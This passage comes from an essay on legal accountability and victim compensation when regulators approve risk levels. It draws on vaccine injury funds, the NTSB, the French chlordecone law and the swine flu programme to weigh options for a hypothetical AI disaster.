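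Few officials face serious penalties for a bad approval. By 2024 the US House of Representatives had impeached only two cabinet members in its history, and the Senate convicted neither. In 1999 a special French court tried three former ministers over blood products contaminated with HIV. It acquitted two and convicted the third without punishing him. Inquiries are therefore better at explaining bad approvals than deterring them, although an official who has to sign a written justification may take more care.

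### Admitting that a level was too high

An American agency runs little risk of liability by admitting a mistake, because the discretionary function exception protects bad policy choices as well as good ones. It may still hesitate, because a developer that has built its business around the approved level may sue, and the agency will have to explain why it changed its mind. The admission will also embarrass the officials who defended the level. The NRC tightened its public radiation limit only in 1991, partly on the basis of advice from 1977.

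A state may admit responsibility and still fight in court when the admission costs it money, as France has done. A law of 12 June 2026 declares that the French state recognises "its share of responsibility" for the harm from chlordecone (Kombila, 2026), but the state did not drop its appeal against the 2025 ruling. In *Sur le désistement de l'État suite à l'entrée en vigueur*, a question to the agriculture minister, William complained that the state was contesting with one hand what it recognised with the other. The government had explained that it wanted France's highest administrative court to clarify the conditions for compensation. That is a legitimate aim, but victims have to wait for the court to decide.

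Having a separate body look for the regulator's mistakes would help. In 1975 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, from the department that includes the FAA, so the board can criticise an FAA approval without having to defend it. A similar board for AI could examine near misses as well as disasters, and could therefore find an overly lenient level before anyone was hurt.

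### Compensation without a lawsuit

A fund can pay victims without proof of fault. The best-known example is the programme that largely replaced lawsuits against US vaccine makers in 1988. It is funded by a tax, now 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer or the FDA made a mistake. If they develop a listed injury within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. For the oral polio vaccine, the list included paralytic polio that began within 30 days, so a child in Berkovitz's position would have had a strong claim.

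By 2025 the programme had compensated roughly 12,000 people, rejected slightly more and paid out about $5 billion. It pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and the same for a death, but it does not cap medical costs. People must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They can then reject its decision and go to court, but the Supreme Court held in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011) that they cannot claim that a vaccine's design was defective.

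A fund can also compensate very few claimants. Claims over Covid vaccines go to a separate programme with a one-year filing deadline and a stricter standard of proof. By mid-2025, the programme had received more than 13,000 claims over Covid vaccines and treatments and paid fewer than 50.

AI disasters would be harder to cover than vaccine injuries, which are rare but regular enough for officials to predict each year's costs. A fund that collected only the expected cost of the chemical plant disaster, $1 million a year, would need 1,000 years to save $1 billion, but the disaster could happen in the first year. Developers would have to contribute after the event, as reactor operators do, or the government would have to lend the fund the money.

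A legislature can also wait until after a disaster to decide how to compensate victims. Congress created a fund 11 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the fund paid about $7 billion. Applicants had to give up the right to sue the airlines. But victims of an AI disaster could not count on Congress to act as quickly.

### Who would be left to sue?

The residents near the chemical plant could face any of these arrangements.

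| Arrangement | Developer | Private assessor | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is only evidence of care, and the developer can pay | Yes | Yes, if careless | Only if officials broke a mandatory rule |
| The same, but the developer is bankrupt and the assessor immune | Only for its remaining assets | Almost never | Only if officials broke a mandatory rule |
| An agency's approval is a full defence or preempts the claim | No | None involved | Only if officials broke a mandatory rule |
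| A private certificate is a full defence, and the certifier is liable | No | Yes, if careless | Only if officials broke a mandatory rule |
| A private certificate is a full defence, and the certifier is immune | No | Almost never | Only if officials broke a mandatory rule |

The third and fifth arrangements usually leave the residents with nobody to sue, even if the developer is rich and the approval was careless. The second has nearly the same result if the disaster bankrupts the developer. The fourth leaves them a defendant, but perhaps one with little money. A certifier with $20 million in assets and insurance could pay only 2% of a $1 billion loss.

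Congress could instead make the government pay. In 1976 insurers refused to cover manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine that the government wanted for the whole population. Congress let injured people sue the United States in the manufacturers' place, and the government paid about $90 million on some 4,000 claims. If Congress did the same for approved AI models, taxpayers would pay for the harm if the agency approved a lenient level, and the agency would have to defend that level to them.
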